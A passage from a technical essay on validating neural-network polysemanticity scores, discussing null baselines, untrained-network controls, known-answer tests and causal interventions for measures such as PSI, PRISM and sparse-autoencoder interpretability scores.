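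| Reliability of unit scores | Variance components; G or Φ with an interval; which choices count as random or fixed | Not needed for a claim about layer means |
| Disagreement | Correlations between specifications; units with the largest spread | Clusters of 20 channels per layer, inspected with encoder B at both values of k |
| Files | Scores for every unit and specification, cluster assignments, code and software versions | One table with a row for each channel and specification |

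## Checking the score against null baselines and known answers

A score can be stable because it measures the same artefact every time. Suppose a tenth of a dataset's images are product photographs on a white background. Many units will have a few of them among their activating examples, and most encoders and clustering algorithms will separate them from the rest. These units will look polysemantic under every specification because of the dataset's composition. A null baseline can reveal this, because random patches from the same dataset would score about as high. A known-answer test can too, because a unit built to respond to one concept would score too high.

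A null baseline should remove the structure that the score is meant to measure and preserve everything else that affects the score. For PSI, the factors to preserve include the number of patches, the encoder and its anisotropy, the clustering method, the prompt list and the mix of classes. If the null leaves the structure in place, even a strongly polysemantic unit scores no higher than the null. If it removes too much, every unit scores higher. For example, a channel for dog faces stands out from pure noise as clearly as a channel for dogs and car fronts.

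### PSI's nulls as described

To calibrate S, Gupta and Kumar multiply all 50 embeddings of a channel by the same random rotation matrix R. For any two embeddings x and y,

$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x^{\top}R^{\top}R\,y=x\cdot y,$$

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Every cosine similarity stays the same, and so does the silhouette of any given partition. The null value can differ from the real one only if k-means starts from different centres and ends in a different partition, or through rounding. Gupta and Kumar note that rotations preserve distances, but they also write that the rotations destroy the geometric structure that S measures.

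One of the two options for D has the same problem. Shuffling the text embeddings among the prompts changes which prompt each of a cluster's similarity values is assigned to, but not the values themselves, so the gap between the two highest stays the same.

The published results don't fit these descriptions. Gupta and Kumar use the AUROC to measure how well each score separates real channels from null data. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a random null draw, so 0.5 means no separation.

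| Score | Expected from the described nulls | Reported for layer4 | Reported for layer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŝ | About 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Q̂ | Above 0.5 if clusters follow classes | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| D̂, with shuffled text embeddings | 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| PSI, with shuffled text embeddings | No higher than Q̂ | 0.987 | 0.940 |

(The running text once gives 0.599 for PSI in layer4, which is probably a typing error, since the introduction says about 0.99.)

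The described rotation can't produce an AUROC of 1.000, so the code may differ from the text. It may, for example, rotate each patch's embedding separately. The 50 embeddings would then point in unrelated random directions, almost equally far apart, and their silhouette would be only a few hundredths. Nearly any set of real patches would score higher than this null, including 50 patches of dog faces. For D, the code may use the other option, prompts from an unrelated domain. This can work, but the replacement list must have the same length as the original and use the same six phrasings per concept, because both affect the gap.

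Even with a correct null, the AUROC would measure only how well PSI separates real channels from random data. The real channels include both polysemantic and monosemantic ones, so this comparison can't establish whether PSI separates the two kinds.

Permuting the cluster assignments does work as a null for Q, because it keeps the cluster sizes and class counts and breaks only the link between clusters and classes. In the earlier example with ten classes and two clusters, each made of whole classes, Q was 0.46. Under permutation it averages 0.07 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the observed value is far above chance.

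This null does not rule out that a high Q̂ reflects the encoder more than the channel. CLIP tends to place images of the same class near one another, so even random patches from a few classes would form clusters that follow the classes. Permuting single patches also treats neighbouring crops of one photograph as independent, although they share a label and nearly always a cluster. Shuffling whole photographs instead of patches would correct this.

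### Why a null with almost no spread makes the score erratic

If the code does follow the text, the calibration of S can turn tiny differences into large ones. Suppose k-means usually finds a partition with a silhouette of 0.20 but occasionally stops at one with 0.19. The calibrated score then depends on which runs happened to stop early:

| Observed S | 20 null draws | z | Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | All 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
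| 0.20 | Nineteen at 0.20, one at 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 0.19 | Nineteen at 0.20, one at 0.19 | −4.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.19 | All 0.20 | Extremely low | 0.00 |

In the last row, the null's standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides −0.01 by the small constant ε. Because PSI is a product, the channel's score drops to nearly zero even though its silhouette fell by only 0.01. If every run finds the same partition, S and the null draws differ only by rounding errors, and the result depends on whether ε is larger than these errors.

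The sigmoid creates the opposite problem for strong units by nearly erasing even large real differences between them. In the example for Q, a value of 0.25 is more than five standard deviations above the null mean and gives a Q̂ of about 0.996. Raising Q to 0.46 can add at most 0.004 to Q̂, so small errors elsewhere determine how two channels with these values rank.

Both effects could contribute to the weak agreement between PSI's rankings at different values of n, but nobody has shown that they do. The reported AUROCs also suggest that the code uses a different null for S. An analyst can test the explanation by saving the null mean and standard deviation for every channel and comparing how stable the raw and calibrated components are. If the raw S ranks channels consistently and Ŝ doesn't, the calibration is causing the instability.

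A rank-based p-value avoids dividing by a tiny standard deviation. With M null draws, it is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null draws at or above the observed value}}{M+1}.$$

With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, so this method also needs many more draws. All strong units still tie at the minimum p-value, so the raw difference from the null mean is better for ranking them. The p-value is useful for deciding whether a unit exceeds the null.

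### Better nulls

The right null depends on which alternative explanation the analyst wants to exclude.

| Null baseline | What it preserves | What a score above it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples from the same data | Dataset, encoder, n, clustering and prompts | An effect of the dataset or the method alone |
| Random examples matched by class or token | The above, plus the unit's mix of classes or tokens | An effect of that mix alone |
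| Gaussian data with the same covariance | The mean and spread of the unit's embeddings | A single elongated cloud |
| The same network, untrained | Data, architecture and the whole pipeline | Structure that exists without learning |

For the simplest null, the analyst draws 50 random patches, runs them through every step of PSI, and repeats this many times. But random patches are usually more varied than those of any real unit, so this null can be easy to beat.

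For a matched null, the analyst replaces each activating patch with a random patch from the same class. If a channel responds to 30 dogs and 20 cars, each null set also contains 30 dogs and 20 cars. A channel that scores no higher than these sets may still be polysemantic, but its score contains no information beyond the class counts. For language models, the analyst instead matches the token on which the unit is active.

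Gaussian data test whether the examples form separate groups or one stretched cloud. The analyst computes the principal components of the unit's 50 embeddings, with variances λ₁ to λ₄₉ and directions e₁ to e₄₉, and generates new points

$$g=\bar{x}+\sum_{j=1}^{49}\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\xi_j\,e_j,$$

where each ξ is an independent standard normal number. Scaling the points to length one makes them comparable with the real embeddings.

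The matched Gaussian null has the same spread as the real data, like the reference data for the gap statistic, which makes it much stricter than random directions. If one concept varies normally along a single direction, splitting the points in half gives a mean silhouette of about 0.55, which is far above the score for random directions but no higher than the score for the matched Gaussian data. This null can't calibrate Q because Gaussian points have no class labels.

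### Randomising PRISM

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compares its neuron descriptions with two randomised baselines on 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The first baseline replaces the activating excerpts with random sentences in random clusters, which Gemini then describes as usual. The second assigns the real descriptions to the wrong neurons. To score each description, Gemini writes ten texts that contain the described concept. The description's AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on one of these texts than on a random control text.

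| Condition | Best of five descriptions | Mean of five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Real descriptions | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* calls the randomised values almost random, which is reasonable for the best of five even though 0.65 looks well above 0.5. With ten concept texts and 1,000 control texts, the AUC of a meaningless description has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five independent ones would average about 0.61. The appropriate baseline for the real descriptions is therefore 0.65 to 0.68 rather than 0.5, and they are still clearly better.

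The randomised values also help interpret another of the paper's tests, in which the excerpts come from different parts of the activation range. Excerpts from the lowest quarter gave a best AUC of 0.69, about the same as random sentences, while those from the top quarter matched the baseline of 0.85.

The same reference values may not apply to SAE latents. The printed AUC formula counts ties as failures, and a latent that is inactive on both texts produces a tie. This may be why the mean AUC for SAE latents on Gemma is only 0.43. Their best-of-five AUC of 0.54 is hard to judge without repeating the randomisations on those latents, but the paper reports randomisations only for GPT-2 XL.

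The comparison with random sets of descriptions, described earlier, tests PRISM's polysemanticity score, which neither randomisation does. Descriptions in a real set are usually much more similar to each other than those in a random set, which shows that the sentence encoder detects some shared meaning among a unit's descriptions. But scores near the random baseline are common in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a unit with such a score could respond to five unrelated concepts or have five poor descriptions.

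Computing the polysemanticity score for the random-sentence condition too could help separate these cases. If Gemini describes random clusters in vague, similar terms, they will look monosemantic. High similarity between descriptions would then be weak evidence that a unit represents one concept.

### Untrained networks and partly random SAEs

The most demanding null uses the real data and the full pipeline but a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

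- the trained model,
- the model at initialisation, before any training,
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance,
- a model randomised in the same way except for its token embeddings,
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs.

For each of 100 latents per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description and then judged which highlighted tokens fitted it. The trained and randomised models often had similar scores, especially for the largest model, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues consider this trend consistent with an earlier study of one-layer transformers, which found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

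Random weights can produce interpretable latents because they preserve much of the input's structure. If an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same sparse features z in new directions. A word also starts from the same vector wherever it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for it even in an untrained network. In one untrained model, two easily described latents responded to "trainers" and "papers" respectively.

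Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many tokens a latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, its token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

Token entropy is 0 bits for a latent that is active on one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. Analysts who report interpretability scores should therefore also report token entropy or use a token-matched null.

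The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE only twice as wide as the layer, with four active latents, reconstructed the activations much worse but scored about as well. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing.

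Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values. In a second, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, at random values.

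On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents, the ordinary SAE had an interpretability score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 in the main text (0.87 in the abstract). Both are detection scores, averaged over 200 latents.

Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that random directions can score as well as learned ones, but the soft-frozen SAE is not very random. If a starting vector u is perpendicular to a true feature v, training can move it to 0.8u + 0.6v, which satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to v.

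The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, and the soft-frozen SAE learns this freely, so fixing the decoder doesn't remove what the score measures. Fixing the encoder removes most of it, and with a fixed encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the mean was at most about 0.79. The score therefore did detect the loss of learning when the null fixed the encoder.

The other metrics also show small but real differences. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with five partly random variants in each of six combinations of layer, model and SAE type, which gives 30 comparisons per metric. They used three seeds. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on how well a single latent identifies a concept, and 20 on editing the model's output.

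The evidence for images is only qualitative. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32 by looking at the images that activated their latents. Some trained latents in two layers had clearer concepts, but many in two other layers were ambiguous. Gupta and Kumar don't report a comparison with an untrained ResNet-50. That comparison would show how much of the difference between layer3 and layer4 comes from architecture and patch size alone.

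### Known-answer tests

A null baseline shows whether a score exceeds chance. To find out whether it ranks units correctly, the analyst needs units whose true structure is known, which first requires a definition of the truth. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define polysemanticity relative to the process that generated the data. They assume that each input is a sum of concept directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The polysemanticity of a latent with direction d is then

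$$1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(d,v_\ell),$$

and an SAE's polysemanticity is the average over its latents. A latent that points along one concept scores 0. If the concepts are perpendicular, an equal mixture of two scores 0.5 and an equal mixture of three scores 0.67.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on the list of concepts, so two analysts with different lists can disagree even if they agree on every measurement. If the list contains "dog" and "cat" as perpendicular directions, a latent for pets that mixes them equally scores 0.5, but it scores 0 if the list also contains that mixture as the concept "pet". A latent for a concept missing from the list can score 1, the maximum.

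In artificial data, the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, mostly those that occurred most often. A score that rises with reconstruction quality would not have shown this difference.

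These data are suitable for testing scores computed from activations or directions, but not PSI or PRISM, which need images or texts to embed.

Gupta and Kumar tested DPMI, their later index, against two known answers. On a toy benchmark, its Spearman correlation with the truth was 0.755, higher than for seven other scores. It also ranked a polysemantic unit above a monosemantic one about 88% of the time. The second test used a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Such networks tend to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so Fourier analysis can show, without any clustering, which frequencies a neuron combines. DPMI's correlation with the known answer was only 0.255 on this test.

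Gupta and Kumar describe this second result as significant (p below 10⁻⁸), which at this correlation implies a sample of about 500 neurons or more. But by the conversion used earlier, the top tenth of neurons by DPMI would include only about 20% of the tenth that are truly most polysemantic, compared with 10% by chance and about 53% on the toy benchmark. Random noise in DPMI is unlikely to explain the low correlation. A score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so noise alone would cause a correlation this low only if DPMI's reliability were about 0.07.

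The toy benchmark may match DPMI's assumptions better. DPMI detects separate bell-shaped components, while a neuron that follows a wave has smoothly varying activations. The Fourier analysis may also measure a different kind of polysemanticity. Either way, the weak result matters for the broader claim, based on DPMI scores, that language models are more polysemantic than vision models (d = 0.803), because if DPMI's accuracy varies this much between two tests, it may also vary between text and images.

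Mencattini and colleagues propose an indirect check for when the true concepts are unknown. They prove that allowing an SAE more active latents and larger errors can't raise the lowest achievable polysemanticity. They then compare pairs of trained SAEs where one has both fewer active latents and a smaller error, and expect that one to be more polysemantic. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, a language-model-based interpretability score contradicted this expectation in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random score.

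This is weaker evidence against the interpretability score than it appears, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each level of sparsity and error. A trained SAE with more active latents and a larger error may just be a poor one, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from being more polysemantic. Mencattini and colleagues say that passing the check can't validate a score. Failing it on individual trained SAEs doesn't rule a score out either.

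Gupta and Kumar report no known-answer test for PSI, but an analyst could build one by combining real channels into an artificial unit. The analyst would choose one channel that responds only to dog faces and another that responds only to car fronts, divide each channel's activations by its maximum, and use the larger of the two values at each position as the unit's activation. The unit's strongest patches will include both concepts, and PSI should rank it above both original channels. The analyst can then combine more channels, make one concept rarer, or use more similar concepts, such as dogs and wolves, to find out when PSI stops detecting the mixture.

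Testing single-concept channels is just as important. If all 50 patches come from one class, Q is 0 for every possible clustering, so its null has no spread and Q̂ is 0.5. If Ŝ and D̂ are also close to 1, perhaps because the patches show dogs in two easily named poses, the channel's PSI is nearly 0.5. A channel that mixes dogs and cars, with a moderate z of 1 on all three components, scores only 0.39, so PSI would wrongly rank the dog-only channel as more polysemantic.

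## What stability does and does not show about features

Even if PSI's rankings never changed, they could still be wrong, for example by always placing a dog-only channel above one that mixes dogs and cars. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree, from validity, which is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure.

### Reliability limits correlation

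Noise in a score weakens its correlation with everything else. The correction for noise in the text-encoder comparison also works in the other direction. If a score X and another measure Y have reliabilities $R_X$ and $R_Y$ and independent errors, the expected correlation between them is

$$r_{XY}=\rho\,\sqrt{R_X R_Y},$$

where ρ is the correlation they would have without noise.

The correlation of 0.42 between PSI rankings from 40 and 50 patches can serve as a rough estimate of PSI's reliability. Suppose human ratings of polysemanticity have a reliability of 0.80. Even if PSI and the ratings measured the same property, their correlation would be only √(0.42 × 0.80) = 0.58. If the noise-free correlation were 0.7, the observed correlation would be about 0.41. A low correlation with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that PSI measures the wrong property, because noise could also explain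 it.

High reliability doesn't guarantee any correlation with another measure. The average brightness of a channel's 50 strongest patches would be almost perfectly repeatable, but it could be unrelated to the number of concepts. The limit also fails if two measures share errors. For example, the correlation between two scores that use the same encoder can exceed the limit because the encoder's mistakes affect both.

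### Repeatable, valid and used

The claim "this channel represents dogs and cars" combines three conclusions: the score is repeatable, it measures polysemanticity, and the network contains and uses a dog feature and a car feature. Stability tests address only the first. Null baselines and known-answer tests address the second. The third needs different evidence, because the examples that activate a unit don't show how later layers use it.

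Suppose two units have identical activations on every input, but later layers read only the second. Both units have the same activating examples, the same clusters and the same score under every specification, yet removing the first has no effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen give a similar example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). They also prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary inputs can't in general determine what an intervention will do.

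Guo and colleagues removed single SAE latents from four language models and tried to predict whether each removal would make the correct answer more or less likely. Predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a regression on the latent's activation. The regression did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token. It predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

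In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

A latent that can't be scored on activating examples can still have a useful description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes latents by the words they promote in the output. One latent had seemed never to activate, so it had no activating examples to score. Its output-based description, about video games, helped the researchers find inputs that activated it.

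### Shared words instead of shared meanings

Suppose a neuron responds to the word "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers. Most sentence encoders would put these texts in separate clusters, so the neuron would look polysemantic under nearly every specification. But it may just detect the word, before the network distinguishes the two meanings.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this effect in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took sentences containing 407 ambiguous words from a collection in which people had marked the meaning of each word. They then compared the neurons' activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

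| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Bank" as a lender in both | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the full range between the most and least similar kinds of pair:

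$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}.$$

M is the average similarity, and a positive ratio means that a shared word adds more overlap than a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. The token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer, already give 0.71. Only GPT-2's first layer exceeds the input's value, and none of BERT's layers do, so most of the processing seems to reduce the effect, although Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect doesn't come merely from the input.

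The effect on the number of polysemantic neurons is also modest so far. After subtracting an estimate of the word effect from a standard polysemanticity score, Ait Hou and Hwa reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because the correction treats only 50 neurons per word as word detectors.

The problem remains in SAEs, where between 18% and 36% of the latents active for a word failed to distinguish its two meanings. An SAE with four times as many latents did about as badly. However, this criterion also counts latents that respond to almost anything. One example latent fails to distinguish the meanings of 232 words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be a detector for any particular word.

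Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a unit's strongest examples share a word and, if they do, testing whether the unit distinguishes the word's meanings. Whether a detector for the word "bank" counts as monosemantic depends on the analyst's list of concepts, as it does with the latent for pets.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

A unit can also show a clear, repeatable pattern that holds only in one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and bags.

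Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in activation space, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within a dataset, the sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but they differ from one dataset to the next.

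Some meanings did carry over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. For 5.9% of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, in both datasets as the neuron's activation rose. If the datasets were independent, the figure would be about 3%.

Later researchers have tried to avoid or measure the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed text collection, but notes that this doesn't help if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes the same weakness in methods that name neurons using annotated data, since a different dataset can lead to a different name.

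*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that many SAE latents were less active on a second text collection, but that the active ones were about equally interpretable on both. This shows only that the scores were stable. A latent could score 0.8 on both collections with an unrelated description for each. To test whether the meaning is stable, the analyst should write the description using one collection and score it on the other.

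### Blind spots that repetition can't reveal

Disjoint samples of a unit's strongest examples can agree perfectly and still miss most of its behaviour. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case where the strongest examples didn't reveal a bias the model was known to have learned, while examples from the middle of the range did. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that the most interpretable latents stay interpretable over their whole range, while the others become much less interpretable as activations weaken. Using only the strongest examples therefore overstates interpretability most for the less interpretable latents.

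Agreement between instruments doesn't rule out a shared blind spot either. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), interpretability scores from two language models acting as judges correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. The paper's training method is meant to reduce splitting, where several SAE latents share a concept, and absorption, where a specialised latent takes over part of a general one's role. Adding the method hardly changed the interpretability scores.

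If the method works as intended, the score must be insensitive to these faults, which is plausible. Suppose a latent for animals stays inactive on dogs because another latent already covers them. The examples that activate it still all show animals, so its description looks accurate. Its failure to activate on dogs would lower its score only if the test happened to include them.

### Unstable scores of real structure

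A score can be unstable even when a unit's examples contain meaningful groups. Concepts often form hierarchies, such as animals, dogs and individual breeds. Clustering a unit's examples with k = 2 might separate dogs from cats, while k = 4 might divide each into two groups of breeds. The score changes because the two settings produce clusters at different levels of the same hierarchy.

The analyst can check for this by running k-means separately with each value of k and seeing whether each small cluster lies almost entirely within one large cluster. For comparison, if there are two large clusters of equal size, a random group of 12 examples would have on average about 61% of its members in whichever cluster holds more of them. Hierarchical clustering isn't suitable for this check because its small clusters always lie within larger ones.

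A network's activations may also allow several adequate decompositions, which is one reason latents fail to recur across training runs. For example, a network might represent the hour of the day as a position on a circle. One SAE could cover the circle with latents centred on 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another with latents centred on 2, 6 and 10. The two SAEs' latents would have different descriptions, and perhaps different scores, for the same circle. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses newer methods that look for subspaces, curved surfaces or nested sets of features instead of single directions.

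Encoders can also disagree because they respond to different real properties of the same images. Suppose a channel responds to tomatoes, red balloons and red traffic lights. An encoder that groups images by object yields three concepts, while one that groups them by colour yields one. Adding encoders and taking a vote can't settle which description fits the channel, but testing it on green tomatoes and red cars would help. A channel that detects tomatoes, balloons and traffic lights should respond only to the green tomatoes, and one that detects red things should respond only to the red cars.

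Sometimes the network's natural quantity isn't on the analyst's list at all. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the two terms, considers a small network that multiplies two numbers. The network can do this using sums and differences, because

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2.$$

A neuron that computes x + y responds when either number is large. It looks polysemantic to an analyst whose only concepts are x and y, but monosemantic to one who also counts x + y as a concept.

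### Whether such a feature belongs to the network

Sceptics can reply that a feature that appears or disappears with the analyst's choices is a product of the analysis rather than part of the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related position on neurons. It compares the images that activate a neuron most strongly with images that three methods generate to activate it, and the results differ widely. The paper therefore considers neurons potentially unreliable to study and recommends SAE latents, whose images were more coherent.

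This view guards against the danger that an analyst will try many specifications and keep the one that produces an appealing feature. But it goes too far if it treats every disagreement as evidence that nothing is there. The circle of hours exists whichever latents cover it. It is better to claim only what all the adequate descriptions have in common, which in this case is the circle.

Comparing predictions would show whether a description of a unit reflects the network or the analyst's choices. The analyst can write down competing descriptions and test them on new inputs where their predictions differ, then on interventions in the network. If one description predicts clearly better than equally simple alternatives, that is a good reason to attribute it to the network. If several predict equally well, the differences between them come from the analyst's choices.

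A channel that responds to both dogs and cars produces a single number at each position, and that number alone doesn't indicate which of the two caused it. Later layers would need information from other channels to separate them. To test whether the network uses such information, the analyst could raise the channel's activation by the same amount in dog images and car images and measure the effect on the classifier's output. If the increase favours dog classes in dog images and car classes in car images, the network combines the channel with other information to separate the two. If the effect is the same in both, the test provides no evidence that the network makes this distinction when it uses the channel.

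### PSI's patch swaps

Gupta and Kumar offer their patch swaps as causal evidence for PSI, but the experiment answers a narrower question. In the ten high-scoring channels, a matching patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15, and they compared this with four controls:

| Control | Reported effect on activation |
|---|---|
| A patch from the channel's other cluster | Significant decrease |
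| A patch from an unrelated unit | Significant decrease |
| A matching patch placed elsewhere in the image | Almost none |
| A change to a different part of the image | No similar increase |

Given the controls, an arbitrary edit probably would not raise the activation. But the matching patches came from the channel's 50 strongest examples, so it is not surprising that they activated the channel again.

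The decrease for the other cluster is harder to explain. That cluster's patches are also among the channel's 50 strongest, so they should activate it strongly if it responds to either of two concepts. Perhaps the surroundings matter, and a patch of foliage activates the channel strongly in a landscape but not between columns. In that case, the channel responds to combinations of patch and context, and the clusters describe it only partly.

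Gupta and Kumar didn't test any low-scoring channels, so the experiment can't show that PSI tracks causal structure. A new dog-face patch would probably also activate channel 1721, the dog-face channel with a lower PSI. A proper test would use channels from the whole range of scores. The results would support PSI if, in high-scoring channels, patches from separate clusters could replace one another but patches intermediate between the clusters couldn't.

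The experiment also measures only the channel's own activation, so it provides evidence about what activates the channel but not about how that activation affects the network's output. To study that effect, the analyst would have to change the activation directly and measure the output.

Even when changing an activation along a direction changes the output, the network may not normally use that direction for the concept being studied. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose an activation has two components. The first is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. If an analyst copies the value along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the concept to one without it, the activation changes from (0, 0) to (0.5,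 0.5). The output changes only because the second component is now 0.5, a value it never has on ordinary inputs.

The opposite error is possible too, because removing a unit may have no effect if other units do the same job.

### The concept-deletion test for TMS

The concept-deletion experiment in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* relates an SAE's mean TMS to the accuracy lost when the researchers removed the latents most useful for recognising a class. They identified these latents by their weights in a linear classifier trained on the SAE's latents.

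Unlike the patch swaps, this experiment includes both low and high scores. For DINOv3, the loss from removing a single latent correlated at 0.84 with the SAE's mean TMS. But each SAE contributes only one mean score to this correlation, so high-scoring latents within an SAE could still matter no more than low-scoring ones, or even matter less.

The classifier also isn't part of the base model, so the loss of accuracy shows which latents this classifier relied on, not which features DINOv3 or CLIP uses.

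For CLIP, a more direct test is possible. The analyst can remove one latent, convert the change back into CLIP's own embedding and see whether CLIP still matches the image to the right class name. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula for such an edit:

$$h'=h+D(z'-z),$$

where h is the original embedding, D contains the decoder vectors, and z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit. Because the edit starts from h, it also keeps the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors can't cause the loss. Correlating each latent's effect with its own TMS would then test the score at the level of single latents.

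### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is one possible explanation for it, but units can be polysemantic without superposition.

Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, f₁ and f₂, and the units' activations are

$$\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

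Both units depend on both features, but a 45-degree rotation gives each feature its own axis. No rotation could do this for three features in two dimensions. PSI can't distinguish these cases because it scores one unit at a time.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists possible causes of polysemanticity other than superposition, including features that the network doesn't represent as directions and correlated features that share a neuron. Training can also amplify an accidental overlap from the initial weights, even if there are enough neurons for every feature. The essay still describes superposition as a likely cause of much of the polysemanticity in real networks, and it gives no clear example of the alternatives in a real network.

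Gupta and Kumar suggest that superposition helps later layers pack complex concepts into fewer neurons. The difference in PSI between layer3 and layer4 doesn't test this, because PSI doesn't count the features in a layer. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* more cautiously calls a neuron's inconsistent pictures "suggestive" of superposition, but the methods that generate them could also produce different pictures of a single concept. A better test would be to look for a rotation of the whole layer that makes its units monosemantic, because if one exists, superposition isn't needed to explain the scores.

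### Which claims the results allow

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about SAE latents. They treat a latent's description as weakly supported if it is based only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it makes correct predictions on unseen examples. Stronger evidence includes difficult counterexamples and a comparison with similar latents. The table below applies the same approach to stability tests.

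| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking changes with the measurement seed alone | None about individual units | Use more examples and average more runs |
| The score repeats with new seeds, but nothing else varied | The score is repeatable under one specification | Vary the examples, clustering and encoder |
| The ranking of units changes, but the difference between layers keeps its sign | The layers differ in their average score in this network | Compare an untrained network and several training runs |
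| The ranking is stable, without a null baseline or known-answer test | The units differ consistently in some property | Use matched nulls and artificial units with known concepts |
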